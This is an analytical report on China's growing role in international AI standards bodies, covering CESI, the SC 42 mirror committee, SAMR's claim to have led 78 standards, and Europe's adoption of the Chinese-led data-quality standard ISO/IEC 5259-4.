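DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) traces China's interest in standards partly to a long-standing concern that it had no say when others set the rules of the internet. China also has a financial motive, because a company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard can collect royalties from everyone who follows it. These motives are compatible with the public-good argument, since a standard can help both its users and its sponsor. The American and British governments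 hope their own standards will do the same.

### SAMR, CESI and the mirror committee

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) represents the country in ISO and the IEC and approves projects for national standards. It is overseen by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does much of the daily work on AI. CESI also runs the secretariat of SAC/TC 28/SC 42, the Chinese mirror committee for SC 42.

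In July 2025 the mirror committee had 62 expert members and 602 member companies, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). SESEC (Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China) is a project that the European Commission and European standards organisations help to fund. The report puts the number of working groups at 27, including ten that the committee formed in 2024 for industrial applications, but a SESEC news item on the same meeting gives a total of 17. A separate General Group, founded in 2018, plans the national system of AI standards and decides which committee handles which subject. CESI's president presented the General Group's report at the July meeting, so the institute takes part in both the planning and the committee work.

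Companies nevertheless do much of the drafting. In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, Zhu (2024) calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led" and finds that research institutes and private companies drafted all of China's national AI standards, and that CESI depends on these drafters. In this respect China resembles the United States more than the usual contrast suggests, but the Chinese state chooses the priorities, supports the drafting and approves the standards.

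Exovera's *A New “Great Game”?* (2022), a study that the US Congress required NIST to commission, found that Chinese governments at several levels subsidise organisations that help write standards, and pay the most to those that contribute to international standards. The subsidies reduce the cost of taking part, which the American system leaves to employers, but they also give companies a reason to submit proposals that nobody needs.

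The mirror committee and the General Group expanded their list of planned standards from 280 in July 2025 to 344 in December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The new national standards that year included a method for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk. It takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on the subject, but adds its own system for grading risks.

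The committee was also writing nine guidance documents on AI agents, seven of them about how agents identify, find and communicate with one another. NIST announced its own initiative on agents two months later. If China proposed an SC 42 project on agents, it could offer a first draft that Chinese companies had already tried out. That would fit the committee's stated aims, which include submitting more proposals to SC 42, converting Chinese standards into international ones, and taking leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data.

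### From Beijing to Chengdu

When SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, CESI had just led more than two dozen organisations in writing a white paper on AI standards. In an analysis published that June, DigiChina described the meeting and the white paper as China's first serious claim to a leading role in AI policy. It also warned that Chinese success in SC 42 might lead to rules that favour the interests of government-driven technical organisations over those of independent civil society groups.

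China has gained many posts since then. Shu Yinbiao, a Chinese power company executive, was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022. The president has prestige and helps run the organisation, but does not control the drafts of a subcommittee such as SC 42. The convenors of SC 42's working groups are much more directly involved in drafting. China already supplied the convenor of the group on computational approaches, and by December 2025, according to SESEC, it had also taken over the data group from the United States, so two of the five groups had Chinese convenors.

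The number of Chinese experts has also grown, but the size of the increase is unclear. The mirror committee had 106 experts registered in SC 42 in July 2025, after recruiting 23 the year before. Wang and Cao report in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) that in November 2026 Sun put the number at 155 across all working groups, and at almost 400 across all ISO and IEC work on AI. But the Chinese term used for the 155 refers to registrations. Someone in three working groups may be counted three times, so the increase from 106 may be smaller than it looks.

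JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, met in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. China sent 29 of the roughly 100 delegates, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. At China's urging, JTC 1 created an ad hoc group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, and appointed the Chinese expert Pan Gang as its convenor. JTC 1 also re-elected the Chinese convenor of its working group on smart cities.

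An ad hoc group studies a question and reports back, so Pan's group cannot write a standard. It is still valuable to China because, if JTC 1 later sets up a permanent committee on neuromorphic computing, Chinese experts will already have helped to define the subject and will be obvious candidates to run the committee.

Other countries could still object when China held a leading role. China already chairs JTC 1's subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, and in Chengdu the chair had to answer questions from Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom about the subcommittee's scope. The subcommittee now has a group working to clarify it.

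### What the figure of 78 standards includes

At the press conference on 24 November 2026, SAMR announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. It described 29 as foundational, covering subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and security. The other 49 apply AI to particular sectors, and 15 Chinese technical bodies coordinate that work. (SAMR also plans to translate 78 of China's own national AI standards into foreign languages. The two lists have nothing to do with each other.)

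"Led" usually means that a Chinese expert proposed or ran the project. China News Service's *我国牵头制定的智慧城市数据利用顶层框架国际标准发布* (2026) reports that a Chinese project leader worked with experts from 11 countries on a smart-city data standard published in August 2026. SAMR uses similar language about projects that have barely begun. Chinese experts "led" in proposing a new JTC 1 project on how well organisations manage data, according to *我国提出的一国际标准提案正式立项* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), but the standard has yet to be drafted.

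The 78 therefore include unfinished work, and SAMR did not say how much. Among the sectoral examples in Fu's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026), a standard on using AI to run cities has only been approved as a project. Two standards on water management have been published, as has the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance.

SAMR did not break the total down by committee either. The best available count for SC 42 comes from SESEC's December 2025 report, which lists 11 documents led by Chinese experts, six of them published.

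| Kind of document | Published | In development in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Data quality process (5259-4); architecture for knowledge engineering (5392) | Describing machine-learning models (25623); measuring performance (4213); adding knowledge to pretrained models (25872-1) |
| Technical Specification | Measuring classification performance (4213); controllability of AI systems (8200) | Risks of generative AI (25568); efficient training (42112) |
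| Technical Report, which sets no requirements | Computational approaches (24372); computing devices (17903) | None |

The number 4213 appears twice because the new project expands on the earlier document. Only two of the six published documents are full International Standards, but six is still a substantial contribution to a committee that had only 28 published documents in June 2024. All six had appeared by the end of that year.

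If all 11 documents are among the 29 foundational standards, they make up 38% of that group and 14% of the 78. SC 42 may have accepted more Chinese projects during 2026, but other committees must account for much of the total. Human-computer interaction, for example, belongs largely to JTC 1's subcommittee on user interfaces. China also leads AI work outside JTC 1. Wuhan University's *WHU professor leads drafting of world's first geographic AI standard* (2025) describes an ISO standard on training data for geographic AI, whose drafting a Wuhan professor led. SAMR's figure plausibly measures Chinese activity across ISO and the IEC, but it poorly reflects China's position in SC 42.

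The total of 78 standards led by China includes some from before 2024, so it is also hard to compare with the government's own target. In 2024, four state agencies said that China should take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024).

### A Chinese-led standard in Europe

ISO/IEC 5259-4, on the quality of data for machine learning, is a better test than the total. CESI proposed it with the AI company iFLYTEK, whose *China's First International Standard for AI Data Quality* (2024) announced the standard's publication in July 2024. ISO and IEC standards do not list their editors, so it is unclear who edited the text.

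The standard describes a process for handling data in organisations that train or evaluate machine-learning systems. A company that wants a model to find fractures in X-rays, for example, would decide what the data must contain, plan how to get the images, collect them and have doctors label them. It would then assess the data's quality, correct what falls short and remove details that could identify patients. Finally, it would supply the data to the people who train the model and retire the data once they no longer need it. The standard does not define particular tools, platforms or services, so it is hard to see how it could favour Chinese products.

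At the November press conference, CESI's vice president, Fan Kefeng, said that EU bodies had adopted 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), confirms the adoption and records that the European standards organisation CEN approved the text on 18 May 2025. JTC 21, the joint European committee on AI, took it over "without any modification". Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, had until November 2025 to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The German edition appeared in September 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it from €124.80.

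Fan's claim about compliance is harder to support. Companies can rely on a European standard to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements only if the European Commission has cited it for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal, so approval by CEN is not enough. If CEN had adopted the standard to support the Act, one would expect the foreword to the European edition to mention the Act and a request from the Commission, but it mentions neither.

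Two days after Fan spoke, China's National Data Administration went further, calling 5259-4 an important reference for compliance assessment in more than 30 European countries, according to Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). The number presumably comes from CEN's list of members, who must adopt the standard nationally, but no company or regulator has to use it.

Even without the exaggeration, this is a considerable achievement. European experts had the opportunity to look for problems in a Chinese-led text, and they adopted it unchanged. China also got the standard through without holding the senior posts, as an American convened the working group on data and ANSI ran SC 42's secretariat.

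European and Chinese experts continued to work together in 2026. German experts contributed to the smart-city data standard, and British experts joined the new project on data management. Fan said China had regular channels with AI standards committees in the EU, Russia and Southeast Asia, according to TMTPost's *市场监管总局：中国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳*. The Chinese mirror committee also planned closer ties in 2026 with CEN/CENELEC, ETSI and ANSI, although the US government wants to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. China has a practical reason to cooperate, since a new SC 42 project needs several countries to nominate experts.

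### Do leading roles give control?

The Dutch research institute Clingendael considers secretariats a key factor in a country's influence, because they reflect a commitment of resources and help to set the agenda. In March 2025 China ran 90 secretariats of ISO technical committees and subcommittees, close behind the United States with 92 but far behind Germany with 134. Clingendael also describes how China might gain votes through bilateral agreements on standards, since a country that already uses Chinese standards at home has a reason to support them in ISO and the IEC. By September 2019 China had signed 90 such agreements with 52 countries and regions, many of them in its Belt and Road programme. European practitioners told researchers that they had seen countries align their votes with China's, although the rules do not allow this.

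Under SC 42's voting rules, however, a Chinese-led voting bloc would find it much easier to block other countries' standards than to pass its own.

China takes part in far more ISO technical committees than it leads. Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary-general, said in July 2025 that about 99% of the committees included Chinese experts but that China led only around 10%, as Cheng reports in *China deepens standards cooperation* (2025). Leading 10% is a large share for one country among more than 160, but it falls far short of controlling the organisation.

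China submitted 505 proposals to ISO and the IEC in 2025, about 16% more than the year before, according to Li's *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (2026). Over the same year, the number of published standards it had led rose by about 27%, to 285. These figures cover every field, including traditional medicine and electricity grids. Many Chinese projects reach publication, but the figures do not measure how many companies use the resulting standards. Exovera found that official Chinese documents heavily emphasise such counts, while the effect on international standards "remains unclear". According to Clingendael, practitioners have also complained to researchers that the volume of Chinese submissions can slow committees down.

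ISO/IEC TS 25568, SC 42's planned guidance on the risks of generative AI, is the best evidence of how much control China has over the content of a project it leads. SAMR calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud experts who contribute to the project presented the Chinese mirror committee with a proposal for a national standard on the same subject, using the international draft as a framework. According to SESEC's account of the meeting, an Alibaba Cloud expert said the international draft's technical content was unlikely to apply directly in China, and the team expected to change so much that the result would not qualify even as a modified version of the international document. Many of the Chinese experts there wanted to publish the national standard first.

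China was therefore leading an international text that its own experts did not plan to adopt at home. Other countries may have changed the draft in ways that made it less suitable for China, or the Chinese drafters may never have tried to include their domestic rules because they knew they would fail. Zhu notes that a Chinese security standard for generative AI begins its list of risks with violations of "core socialist values". It seems unlikely that two-thirds of SC 42 would vote for such a provision.
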